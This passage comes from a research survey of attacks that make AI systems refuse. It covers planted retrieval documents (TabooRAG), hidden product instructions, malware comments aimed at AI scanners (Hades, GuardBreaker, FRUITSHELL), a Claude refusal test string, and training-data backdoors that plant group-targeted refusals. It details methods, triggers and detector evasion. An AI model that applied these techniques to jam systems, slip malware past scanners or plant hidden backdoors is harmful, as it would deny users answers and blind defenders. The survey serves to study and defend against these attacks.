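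Blockers of this kind are easy to detect because they look like gibberish. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, averaged 291 for blockers and 16 for ordinary documents. Rewording the user's question cut the attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%. But even without an attack, rewording made the system fail to answer between 5% and 14% of the questions it could answer in their original wording, depending on the model. SecAlign, which trains models to ignore instructions in retrieved material, kept the attack's success rate at 20% or less. A similar method, StruQ, stopped many explicit instructions but often made the optimised blockers more effective.

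### Documents that work on models the attacker has never tried

An attacker can instead plant a plainly worded instruction or a harmful request. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) uses harmful requests in an attack called MutedRAG and describes guardrails themselves as an attack surface. MutedRAG is simple and requires few resources, but it is much less effective against a newer model. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, it blocked 68% to 75% of questions on Llama 3 8B but only 2% to 6% on GPT-5.2.

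Li and colleagues' own attack, TabooRAG, plants a document that reads like a reference article and contains no gibberish or instructions. The document presents the subject of the question as dangerous, discriminatory or legally restricted, which gives the model a seemingly good reason not to answer. If the question asks who someone is, for example, the document might claim that a court has protected the person's identity.

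The attacker can prepare a document without contacting the target system, then add it to that system's collection once. One language model writes a candidate document, and the attacker tests it on a stand-in retrieval system to see whether it ranks highly and whether a second model then refuses to answer. If either test fails, the first model tries again using information about the failure. Saving successful approaches for reuse on similar questions raised the blocking rate on GPT-5.2 from 46.3% to 76.3% on one dataset. The attack averaged nine model calls per question, compared with 3,913 for Shafran and colleagues' method.

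Li and colleagues tested the attack on nine models with 200 questions from each of three public datasets. Planting one document per question blocked answers to between 46.0% and 94.5% of the questions that the models could otherwise answer. GPT-5.2 was among the most vulnerable, with rates of 76.3% on Natural Questions, 68.5% on MS MARCO and 94.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. The attack seems to have failed mainly when the system did not retrieve the planted document. The system retrieved it for 82.4% of the Natural Questions items, 70.6% of the MS MARCO items and all of the HotpotQA items, so GPT-5.2 failed to answer nearly every time it received the document.

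The highest figure deserves some caution. Li and colleagues left out questions that a model couldn't answer before the attack, and the published percentages suggest that only about 65 HotpotQA questions remained for GPT-5.2. They also counted any failure to answer as a successful attack, even when the model said it didn't have enough information. The rates are therefore a fairly good measure of how often the attack prevented an answer, but they overstate how often a safety constraint was the cause.

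A real attacker would also have to predict each question and plant a document for it in a collection that the system uses. Li and colleagues worked with public datasets in a closed setting, where no moderator could remove a false article. They didn't test the attack on any Claude or Gemini model, or on OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra.

### Why shared refusal criteria help an attack transfer

TabooRAG documents transferred to other models far better than the earlier strings did. Documents that Li and colleagues had tested only on Llama 3 8B caused GPT-5.2, a much larger model from another company, to refuse 83.3% of Natural Questions items.

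The difference probably comes from what each attack exploits. A near-random string depends on how one model's weights respond to it, so it may not work on a model with different weights. A document about a court order works through its meaning. Developers train their models to refuse in many of the same areas, such as physical harm, discrimination, privacy and illegal conduct, so a document that triggers a refusal in one model is likely to trigger one in others. Li and colleagues call this overlap alignment homogeneity. It fits Xue and colleagues' finding that harmless cues become tied to refusal in training, because models trained on similar harmful examples would pick up similar cues.

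If models share refusal criteria, the same documents should succeed or fail across many of them. Let C be the number of the nine models that a given document blocks, and let pₘ be the overall blocking rate for model m. If the models responded independently, the variance of C would be:

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p₉(1 − p₉)

The variance in how many models each document blocked was 3.2 times what independent responses would produce, with some documents blocking nearly every model and others almost none. Results from other companies' models also predicted whether a document would block a given model, with a score of 0.803, where 0.5 is chance. The words and phrases in the question and document were much weaker predictors, so a few stock expressions probably don't explain the pattern.

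This shows that the models share a weakness, but it may not lie in their refusal training. A well-written false document might persuade any competent reader that the information is unavailable, and a model that declined for that reason would still count as blocked. Li and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. In five open models, they measured how far each kind of planted text moved the activations towards those typical of refusal. TabooRAG documents often moved them past the midpoint between activations for harmless and harmful requests in all five, while older attacks mostly failed to do so in the newer models. Li and colleagues couldn't make the same measurement in GPT-5.2 because its weights are private.

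### Defences against plausible documents

Defences that look for strange text or hidden commands have little to detect in a TabooRAG document, which has a perplexity similar to that of ordinary documents. The table shows the share of questions the attack blocked on GPT-5.2 under each defence Li and colleagues tried.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
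| Rewording the question | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Filtering retrieved passages for injected instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Filtering retrieved passages for relevance | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Checking each refusal a second time | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Screening new documents for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Screening new documents with a fake-news classifier | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

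Checking a refusal a second time tends not to overturn it, because the planted document contains a plausible safety reason for refusing. Filters that examine every retrieved passage can even help the attacker by removing genuine passages and leaving the false one.

Filters work better against attacks that contain instructions. One such attack, from the SafeRAG benchmark of attacks on retrieval systems, puts an instruction to refuse inside a safety warning about the question. This attack blocked 87.7% of HotpotQA questions on GPT-5.2, but none after a filter screened new documents for injected instructions. The same filter reduced TabooRAG's rate on those questions only to 76.0%.

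Research on poisoned documents often focuses on false answers rather than refusals. *GuardRAG* (2026), which presents a defence that filters retrieved documents, counts an attack as successful only if the response contains the wrong answer the attacker chose. A system that refused every question would look perfectly secure on that measure. *GuardRAG* also reports how often the system answers correctly. Refusals would lower that figure, but so would ordinary mistakes, so a developer would have to count refusals separately to find out whether a defence stops jamming.

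### Demotion instead of refusal

A planted document can also harm someone without making the model refuse. Sellers have a motive to hide instructions in web pages that tell AI systems to recommend their products, and Microsoft reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had done something similar. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) found that such an instruction can make some models recommend the product less.

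Paeng gave seven models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds and asked for the two best products. Four of the documents covered a lesser-known brand, Edifier, and Paeng altered one of those four. The table shows how often four of the models put the Edifier product in their top two. The instruction was to recommend Edifier, and in the "persuasion" version Paeng also made the document about three times as long and added sales language, such as unfounded claims to be the best.

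| Model | Unaltered documents | Instruction added | Instruction and persuasion added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 0% |

Most of the fall from 54% to none in 50 trials came from the instruction alone. Sales language without an instruction raised the brand's rate to 70% with Sonnet and 66% with Opus, though the change for Opus could be due to chance.

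Opus seems to have penalized three honest documents about Edifier as well as the altered one. When Paeng replaced the altered document with a review of a brand outside the comparison, Opus still recommended Edifier in 28% of trials, based on the other three. With the altered document present, the rate was 8% for the instruction alone and zero for the full version. The penalty didn't spread to every brand, since an instruction planted in a document about Apple's earbuds left Edifier's rate roughly unchanged.

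The evidence for this spread is much weaker for Sonnet, which recommended Edifier in 8% of trials both when the document was missing and when it contained only the instruction. Results for other brands were also less dramatic. The full version cut Opus's recommendations of Apple's earbuds from 76% to 42%. Its recommendations of Samsung's fell from 34% to 20%, but that drop could be due to chance.

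In these trials, Opus recommended other brands without ever refusing, so neither the user nor Edifier would have seen a sign that anything was wrong. A rival could plant the same pro-Edifier instruction in a review, and the model's trained distrust of hidden instructions would then harm Edifier. Demotion might be a sensible response if Edifier had planted the instruction itself, because it would punish an attempt to manipulate the model, but the model has no reliable way to tell who wrote it.

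A rival would need to know which model the shopping service uses, because a wrong guess would promote the competitor. All the GPT models Paeng tested responded in the opposite way, and the full version raised GPT-5.4's recommendations of Edifier from 24% to 90%. Paeng attributes the contrast to differences in safety training, but the Claude and GPT models differ in many other ways, and even Haiku behaved differently from the larger Claude models. The models' different responses to a planted instruction also suggest a limit to the shared criteria that Li and colleagues describe. Models may treat the same subject as dangerous but still respond differently to instructions in a document.

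Paeng tested four additions to the model's standing instructions as defences. A specific warning to ignore injected instructions raised Opus's rate from 8% to 20% but left Sonnet's about the same, at 6%. Telling the model to judge products by specifications such as noise cancelling, battery life and price worked better, raising the rate to 36% for Opus and 22% for Sonnet, although neither returned to its original rate. Combining the warning with these criteria didn't help Opus any further and lowered Sonnet's rate back to 6%.

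These results come from one product category in one language, with 50 trials per condition for the models that showed the effect. Paeng also placed all 40 documents directly in the model's input, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real search would retrieve the altered one.

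## Malware that makes AI scanners refuse to look

In 2026, security researchers found refusal-triggering text in malware from real attacks. The attackers had aimed the text at the language models that many companies now use to check software before installing it. Models are useful for this because they can often tell that scrambled code is suspicious even when they can't unscramble it. But a model has to read the code to check it, so the malware's author writes part of the model's input.

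### A clean verdict or no verdict

An attacker can use this access to make the model classify the file as harmless, or to stop it from giving any verdict. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes the second approach in a sample that the security company JFrog had flagged.

If a company's software installs a new package unless the model answers "malicious", an attacker can exploit the model's refusals. The attacker adds text on a forbidden subject to set off a guardrail, and the model replies "I can't help with that". Because that reply isn't "malicious", the software installs the package. This is easier than getting the model to answer "clean", which requires overcoming whatever evidence it finds in the code.

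Training a model to ignore instructions inside files makes it harder for an attacker to persuade the model, but it doesn't stop the attacker from triggering a guardrail that reacts to the subject of the text. Making the guardrail more sensitive can even help the attacker. The company could have a person check every file the model refuses, so that the attacker gains only a delay. But Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, warns that even a delay may give the attacker time to finish an intrusion.

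### Comments that ask for a clean verdict

Malware authors first tried to persuade AI scanners not to analyse their files. FRUITSHELL, a short script from 2025, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author began it with a two-line comment, which is text that a computer skips when it runs a program. In the comment, the author told AI systems that they needn't analyse the file because it only generated prime numbers, although the script contains no code for doing so.

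Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists FRUITSHELL as malware that attackers had used in real operations. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a study for Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) found the same comment word for word in nine other scripts over the next 15 months. At least four attackers had copied it.

The copying shows that such a comment is easy to add, but not that it works. In June 2025, the security company Check Point found malware whose author had told AI systems to forget their instructions and report detecting nothing. Check Point ran the code through an AI analysis system, which still recognised it as malicious, according to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*.

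Cloudflare (2026), which runs customers' code on its network, tested the method on a larger scale after finding thousands of lines of such comments in one script. Its researchers took 100 scripts they knew were malicious or abusive and inserted up to 1,000 comments claiming that the code was safe. They then asked seven models for verdicts, making a total of 18,400 calls.

The comments affected models differently. With 20 comments, one of the cheaper models caught 67% of the scripts, down from 90%. Another caught 75%, up from 65%. Average detection across the seven models fell only from 68% to 67% with 20 comments, and rose to 75% with 1,000.

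Cloudflare concludes that the comments work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. The models caught 53% of the scripts in such files, compared with about 98% when comments made up more than a quarter of the file. File size could explain much of this difference, because 1,000 comments make up a smaller share of a larger file. Even without comments, the models caught 94% of scripts under 100 kilobytes and only 18% of those over 3 megabytes. The test also included no harmless scripts, so it can't rule out that models that caught more malware had just become more likely to call any script with such comments malicious.

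Some of the strongest models also returned garbled text or a refusal when given 1,000 comments meant to elicit a clean verdict, so they gave no verdict at all. Cloudflare warns that a system that blocks scripts only after a clear "malicious" verdict would let these scripts through.

### Hades

On 8 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of six bioinformatics packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) describes how they did it. The packages carried a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals passwords and access keys from developers' computers and uses them to publish more infected packages. Researchers call this version Hades.

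The worm's file began with a 99-line comment, and the harmful code was on line 101. In the comment, the attackers claimed to suspend the reader's safety rules and demanded instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. They presumably wanted a refusal rather than the instructions.

Socket, a company that scans public packages for malware, writes in *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* that the comment could make a poorly designed scanner refuse, lose track of its task or reach a verdict before it gets to the harmful code. But Socket calls it "not a magical bypass", because conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what a program does when it runs, work as well as before. Socket counted 471 infected package versions in the wider campaign.

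The attackers seem to have used another tactic besides triggering refusals. In the same campaign, the security company StepSecurity found a comment with instructions for AI systems to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean, according to WeLiveSecurity.

Hades had other giveaways that didn't depend on a model's verdict. For example, the attackers uploaded the Python packages with a JavaScript tool, which Raj calls an immediate red flag. Raj's company, Endor Labs, reported the six packages, and PyPI quarantined them all within 24 minutes of publication. By then, stolen data had begun to reach the attackers' account. The theft doesn't show that the comment fooled a scanner, because developers who installed the packages without scanning them would have lost their data anyway.

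### GuardBreaker

Researchers at ESET found a simpler version of the same idea, which they named GuardBreaker, in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The attackers used a script designed to install MATCHBOIL, a program that downloads further malware. They had placed a request for help with building a nuclear weapon in a comment in the script. WeLiveSecurity published a full account in September 2026.

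ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group and the only known user of MATCHBOIL. The group usually targets transport and energy organisations. According to Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, it has also broken into networks and handed them over to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

The comment suggests that UAC-0099 expected its target, or someone investigating the attack, to use an AI scanner. That would fit the group's other recent attacks, in which its malware checked whether common analysis tools were running. But ESET describes GuardBreaker only as an attempt to stop a scanner, and does not report that it stopped any.

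Other malware authors have tried to prevent a verdict without causing a refusal. One repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times at the start of a file, apparently to use up the model's limit on how much text it can read at once. *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Gaslight, malware for Apple computers, tries to make AI analysis show errors. A scanner that treats a missing answer as a pass would be vulnerable to these methods too, even if its guardrail never misfired.

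### The same file on different models

JFrog tested whether this kind of comment works. Its sample came from the same Shai-Hulud campaign and began with text resembling classified documents about weapons. The harmful code below it was heavily scrambled but otherwise ordinary for this worm. Cohen reports that the researchers gave the file to several models through chatbots, through an API (the interface other software uses to call a model), inside a coding agent and on a local computer.

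| Model | How JFrog used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Chatbot, API and the agent Claude Code | Blocked every time |
| Gemini | API | Blocked |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Not broken down by type of access | Identified the malware |
| Qwen | Local computer | Identified the malware |

The models that identified the malware also pointed out the planted text. Gemini recognised the malware in one setting but returned nothing useful in the other, so skill at analysing code doesn't by itself determine whether a model identifies malware.

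In the blocked cases, JFrog's researchers could often see mentions of the scrambled code and even the planted text in the model's response as it appeared. The guardrail then replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal. The attackers therefore didn't need to fool the model, because the guardrail kept the model's findings from reaching the user.

Cohen also considers why the attackers put the text at the top. An agent may read a file piece by piece, and text at the top can stop it before it reaches any code. A guardrail that checks the whole file at once would react to the text anywhere in it.

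According to Cohen, the results depended almost entirely on whether a guardrail came before the analysis. That fits the local Qwen model better than ChatGPT, since OpenAI also puts safety filters around its models. A more likely explanation is that some guardrails react to weapons-related text wherever it appears, while others take into account that the user has asked for an analysis of a file. The test can't confirm this because the companies' guardrails are private.

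The test also used only one file, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails. A commercial scanner might prepare the file differently or have access to a model with fewer restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* offers some informal support for the Claude result. It describes a user who asked Anthropic's Fable to scan the Hades file and was told that the chat had been paused, though the article calls this unscientific.

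### Evidence that the method often fails

An earlier experiment had a different result. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) added various kinds of misleading material to a harmless program and gave it to Claude Opus 4.6. Weapons-related text, false comments and legal threats had no effect. In all seven tests of such material, the model recognised it as unused code or an attempted prompt injection and carried on.

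Code that worked like real malware had more effect. When Guzmán Lorenzo added readable functions for tasks such as collecting passwords and writing ransom notes, Opus refused in all three runs, as did the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But in a single trial with scrambled malware, Opus unscrambled the code and explained it. If that result is typical, attackers who scramble their code to hide it from scanners may also make a refusal less likely.

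These refusal figures may include some useful warnings, because an automatic check counted any response containing certain phrases, such as "malware" and "do not run", as a refusal. The count did agree with Guzmán Lorenzo's judgment on the ten runs checked by hand.

The result may differ from JFrog's because the text was different. The Hades comment was a long, explicit demand for weapons instructions, which might trigger a guardrail that a few weapons-related strings would not. The two tests may also have used different Claude models with different guardrails.

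Text of this kind can also cause refusals in models that run without a separate guardrail. *Acoda* (2026) proposes that developers use it to protect their own code from AI analysis. In a small trial, two older open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, analysed ten altered programs three times each. Both models refused at least once, but in fewer than half the runs. The added text combined an example of dangerous code with an instruction not to analyse it, so some of these refusals may have come from obeying the instruction rather than from safety training.

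In a broader Cisco Talos study, Fetterman traced text aimed at AI analysis through 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The samples belong to four families (groups of closely related malware), including FRUITSHELL. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, and a typical technique presumably did worse. The study covers any text meant to influence the analysis, including requests for a clean verdict, so the 35% isn't a refusal rate.

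A 35% success rate could still be useful to an attacker, since adding the text takes almost no effort. If an attacker published 100 malicious packages and the only check was a model that would otherwise catch them all, about 35 would get through. If a conventional scanner also checked every package and caught 90% of them regardless of the added text, only three or four would get through.

The text can also make the malware easier to detect. Fetterman points out that the text has to be in plain language for a model to read it, so defenders can search for it. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a set of tools published by Talos that does this. CAIRN searches information that other tools have already extracted from suspicious files, including text addressed to AI systems, and doesn't need to download or run the malware.

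None of this evidence shows that refusal-triggering text has defeated a named security product in a real attack. The reports on the real attacks, on PyPI and in Ukraine, describe what the attackers tried but not how a particular victim's scanner responded. JFrog's test did produce refusals, but from general-purpose AI products under test conditions.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that the method has never worked. Researchers can study only the malware that someone has found, and a file that a scanner missed would be absent from their collections until someone detected it another way. Even then, they would need the scanner's records to tell whether it missed the file because it refused to analyze it.

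### A test string that stopped Claude

Until May 2026, an attacker could make Claude refuse by using a string of characters from Anthropic's documentation instead of writing about weapons. The string caused a refusal whenever Claude read it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that it was meant to let developers test how their software handled refusals without having to write a forbidden request. Anthropic's guardrails can interrupt Claude partway through a response, which leaves the developer's software with an unfinished answer and a code that means "refusal", but no message for the user.

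Frichette warned that other attackers could put the string in a support ticket, a shared document or an error log that Claude would later read. Chat software often sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message, so a single copy of the string could make every later request fail until someone removed it. An attacker could also learn from a refusal that the product used Claude. The near-random strings in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues did similar damage to other guardrails, but an attacker had to search for those, while this one was published in the manual.

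Some people used the string to keep Claude away from their own writing. Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a personal website. In Aphyr's tests, Claude paused the chat when a user asked about a page that contained the string. This worked only when the page displayed the string in a certain format, and Claude sometimes read an older cached copy of the page that lacked the string. The string had no effect on other companies' models.

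This use meets the three conditions for an attack surface, even if many people would think a website owner has the right to turn AI systems away. The owner controlled what Claude read, Claude's software accepted the refusal as correct, and a user who had asked an ordinary question lost the conversation. A reader of the blog asked whether the string would also stop Claude from working on a software project. Aphyr thought it would and was inclined to try it.

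Frichette also cites a report of malware containing the string, which could serve the same purpose there as the weapons-related text in Hades. Anthropic has since changed Claude's behaviour, and by May 2026 the string no longer caused a refusal.

Anthropic could disable the string without weakening any protection, because the string was harmless. It can't do the same for the text in Hades, which appeared the following month, because Anthropic's guardrails still have to block real requests for help with weapons. The guardrails would have to distinguish a user who makes such a request from a user who wants to know whether a file containing one is safe to install.

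## Refusals planted through training data

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can teach the model to refuse, and the refusals last until someone retrains it. Refusal-triggering text in a document or file, by contrast, works only when a model reads it. The attacker might want the model to refuse everything, but a developer would soon notice that. An attack that makes the model refuse only when a trigger appears, or only requests about one topic or group of people, is harder to detect because the model still works normally for most users.

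### Refusing everything

Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, trained small language models to refuse ordinary questions. They started with 52,000 instructions that GPT-4 had answered and replaced 1% to 10% of the answers with refusals. To write each refusal, they had GPT-3.5 explain why it couldn't answer. They then used the data to train three models of up to 6.7 billion parameters from OPT, a family Meta released in 2022.

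The trained models invented refusals for questions that weren't in the training data. When asked how to fix an air conditioner, one replied that it had no access to the appliance. Shu and colleagues counted a refusal only if it gave a reason, because a plausible reason keeps users from suspecting a problem. The planted refusals had an average perplexity of 3.68, slightly below the 3.90 of the genuine answers, so a filter that looks for improbable text would not find them. A stock apology that Shu and colleagues tried for comparison averaged 8.32.

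These refusals don't closely resemble the ones a safety constraint produces. In the published examples, the stated reason is mostly a lack of information or ability rather than potential harm, but the user still gets no answer.

Zhang and colleagues needed far fewer examples. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a customer's own copy of a model on data the customer supplies, and uploaded ten harmless requests, each paired with a refusal. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless requests in their tests, but GPT-4o refused only 2.3%.

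### Refusing when a trigger appears

Zhang and colleagues also planted a backdoor with 20 training examples. Requests that contained a trigger were paired with a refusal, and the rest with a normal answer. The trigger was a polite, unremarkable sentence like those in many prompt templates. When it was present, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

The trigger probably made refusal easier to learn, because a model can learn to refuse when it sees one particular sentence more easily than it can override everything it has learned about answering harmless requests. But the second dataset was also twice as large, which may account for part of the difference.

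Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models refused without the trigger. This matters because the ten examples without a trigger had already made GPT-3.5 refuse most requests. If the model with the backdoor also did so without the trigger, the attack would be conspicuous. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which tests a way of removing backdoors, reports that training on an earlier benchmark's data often produced the planted refusal even without the trigger. To correct this, the researchers added harmless requests with ordinary answers to the data.

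Zhang and colleagues again credit better reasoning for GPT-4o's resistance, although it is not a reasoning model. GPT-4o might instead be resistant because OpenAI's service trains the two models with different settings, or because it needs more examples.

A trigger can be a writing style rather than a specific phrase. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) tests a defence against planted refusals and toxic answers, and one of its triggers is the style in which GPT-4o rewrites a request. Anyone who had GPT-4o polish their question could set off such a backdoor, and there would be no suspicious sentence to delete.

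### Refusing one group of people

An attacker who wants a model to discriminate against a group doesn't need to add a trigger, because a mention of the group serves as one. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) call this attack Subversive Alignment Injection (SAI) in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*. They used it to make models refuse questions about men, questions about the US Democratic Party, and questions from gamers and lawyers.

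An attacker who trains a model to refuse questions about men's diets, careers and health might also teach it to refuse questions about those topics in general. To prevent this, Al Mamun and colleagues added contrast examples, which pair the same questions about another group with helpful answers. The refused and answered questions then differ only in the group, so the model learns to refuse because of the group. Xue and colleagues' remedy for over-refusal also uses harmless examples, but the attacker uses them to limit refusals to questions about the targeted group.

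In the main version of the attack, the attacker distributes a poisoned adapter. An adapter is a small set of weights trained to customise a model without changing its original weights. Many developers share adapters on sites such as Hugging Face. The attacker trains one on poisoned data, uploads it and waits for someone to build a product with it. The attack requires only modest hardware and no access to the product's users.

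Al Mamun and colleagues trained each adapter on 10,000 examples, including 8,500 general instructions and 300 examples of safe refusals. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 12%, and refusals of the target rose with it. The table shows some of the results, where the gap is the demographic parity gap, with an answer counted as the positive decision.

| Model | Target | Share of poison | Refusal rate for the target | Gap (percentage points) |
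|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Average of the four targets | 12% | 90.5% | 88.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Average of the four targets | 2% | 68% | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A whole topic or group | 2% | 72% | 68 |
| Llama 2 7B | One subject within a topic | 0.2% | 73% | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One subject within a topic | 0.2% | 76% | 73 |

An attacker needs much less poison to target a narrow topic, such as the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, than to target the party as a whole, because people can ask about a party in many more contexts. Even at 12% poison, Llama 2 refused only about 2% of questions on other topics. Its helpfulness and safety scores stayed close to those of unpoisoned models, so a developer who ran only standard tests would have little reason to suspect the adapter.

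The small percentages understate how much the model trained on poisoned examples. Al Mamun and colleagues made 100 passes through the training data, so at 2% poison the model trained on each of 200 poisoned examples 100 times. Shu and colleagues made three passes through theirs. The share of poison matters little to an attacker who distributes an adapter, because that attacker builds the whole dataset and the developer who downloads the adapter never sees the data. It matters more to an attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's data.

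### A medical chatbot and a CV screener

Al Mamun and colleagues then built products on poisoned models. One was based on ChatDoctor, an open-source medical chatbot that asks patients for their name, gender, age and ethnicity before giving advice. They took a Llama 7B model with a poisoned adapter and trained it further on 10,000 real doctor-patient exchanges, as a developer would. This weakened the planted refusals but didn't remove them. With 1% poison in the original adapter's data, the chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, and almost none of the same questions from others.

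The test used 100 questions for each group. That result is consistent with a true refusal rate of about 16% to 32%, but the difference between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The other product was a CV screener based on Llama 2 13B. The researchers trained it to refuse to summarise the CVs of Stanford University graduates. With 1% of its training data poisoned, it rejected 27 of 100 Stanford graduates whose CVs fitted the job. When the researchers changed only the name of the university, it rejected 2.

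The screener first summarises the CV, then compares the summary with the job description. If the model refuses to write the summary, the second step has no evidence of the candidate's qualifications and gives a low score. A patient whose question a chatbot refuses can see the refusal and ask someone else. Here the employer sees what looks like a weak candidate, and neither the employer nor the rejected graduate learns that the model refused.

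In nine other kinds of chat product, including education, business and marketing, poisoning 1% of the training data produced refusal rates of up to 40% for the targeted ethnicity and under 10% for others. The attack worked less well on extra prompts that GPT-4 wrote than on the original test prompts, so the rates depend partly on how people phrase their questions.

### Why detectors missed the poison

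Al Mamun and colleagues tested several existing methods of detecting poison. PEFTGuard, a classifier that examines an adapter's weights, caught adapters with conventional poison but classified all ten SAI adapters as harmless, even after the researchers retrained it with SAI adapters aimed at other targets.

Another detector examines a model's activations as it processes a prompt. Its accuracy was at least 98% on two conventional backdoors, but between 5% and 13% on SAI. The low figures presumably give the share of refused prompts that the detector caught, since half the test prompts were normal and half were refused, and guessing would be right half the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the detector had trained on one of the conventional triggers. For SAI, it trained on refusals about men and then had to recognise refusals about the Democratic Party. But a defender also has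 to train a detector without knowing which group the attacker has chosen.

A developer who has the training data can also try to remove the poison before training. One method measures the model's loss on each example early in training and discards those with the highest loss. It assumes that a model learns ordinary tasks faster than an attacker's unusual ones. Al Mamun and colleagues applied it to 10,000 examples, of which 1% were poison. Removing the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would, so the remaining data would still be about 1% poison.

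A developer can detect the attack more easily if they suspect which group it targets. They can ask the model the same questions about different groups and compare the answers, as Al Mamun and colleagues did to measure the attack. This is practical for a short list of ethnicities or genders, but an attacker could choose any university, company or political cause.

Defences for federated learning did no better. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model on their own data and send only their weight changes to a central server. A malicious participant can poison its data and also alter its loss function so that mistakes on the refusal examples count more. With one malicious participant out of ten, the shared model refused 58.75% of questions about the targets after data poisoning alone, and 66.25% after the participant also altered the loss. With two malicious participants,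 it refused at least 91% of questions about the Democratic Party under each of four defences that limit or reject suspicious changes.

### Whether refusals are easy to teach

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that detectors miss SAI because safety training has already taught the model to refuse. Learning to refuse a new topic changes only how the model begins its answer, whereas learning to give biased answers changes everything it writes about the topic.

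They state this in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a model now refuses a question with probability p and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability α. The smallest change that achieves this is:

cost = α × log(α / p) + (1 − α) × log((1 − α) / (1 − p))

The same formula gives a minimum cost for any other kind of answer, where p is the probability that the model already gives that kind of answer. Also changing which answers of that kind the model gives adds a reshaping cost.

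For example, suppose a model refuses 1% of harmless questions about a group and an attacker wants it to refuse 90%. The KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old is about 3.8, using natural logarithms. If the attacker instead wants the model to make a false claim in 90% of its answers, up from 0.01%, the divergence is at least 8.0. If the attacker would settle for curt, unhelpful answers 90% of the time, and the model already gives them 10% of the time, it is only about 1.8. Refusal therefore requires a smaller change than behaviour the model almost never shows, but a larger change than some other ways of treating a group badly.

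The paper's formal statement that refusal costs no more than the alternative whenever there is any reshaping cost is too strong. In the example of curt answers, that would be true only if the reshaping cost were more than 2. The paper's experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Al Mamun and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 prompts paired with refusals, and separately on the same prompts paired with answers they chose because the model was unlikely to give them. The refusals required smaller changes to the weights, but the formula predicts this result whenever the alternative answers are unlikely enough.

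Quiet attacks that don't use refusals also seem possible. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a method that plants racist or sexist bias through training examples that look harmless.

It is also doubtful that prior safety training makes new refusals much easier to learn, since models without it learned them too. The original Llama 7B, which Meta released without safety training, refused 87.75% of questions about the targets, almost as many as Llama 2 7B. Shu and colleagues' OPT models had no safety training either. These models may have learned to refuse from the other refusals in the same training data, since Al Mamun and colleagues included 300 safety examples and Shu and colleagues' data already contained some refusals.

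The loss experiment has the same problem. Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples had low loss because an aligned model had already learned to refuse, but they ran the experiment on the original Llama 7B, which had not been aligned. A simpler explanation is that refusals are short and formulaic. Once a model has seen a few, it can predict most of the words in the next one, whether or not it has had safety training.

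Other evidence gives the argument some support. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that planted refusals were harder to suppress than other backdoors, and suggests that they reuse the mechanisms behind legitimate refusals. If so, a developer who suppressed those mechanisms to remove the planted refusals could also weaken the model's protection against misuse.

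Al Mamun and colleagues also examined a poisoned model's activations and found a direction that separated questions about the Democratic Party from other questions. They call it a new refusal direction, but it might simply represent the party, because the two sets of questions differed in topic as well as in whether the model refused them. Comparing it with the model's ordinary refusal direction, as measured by Arditi and colleagues' method, would show how similar the two are.

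### How many examples an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage of the training data they make up. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison because they train on so much text.

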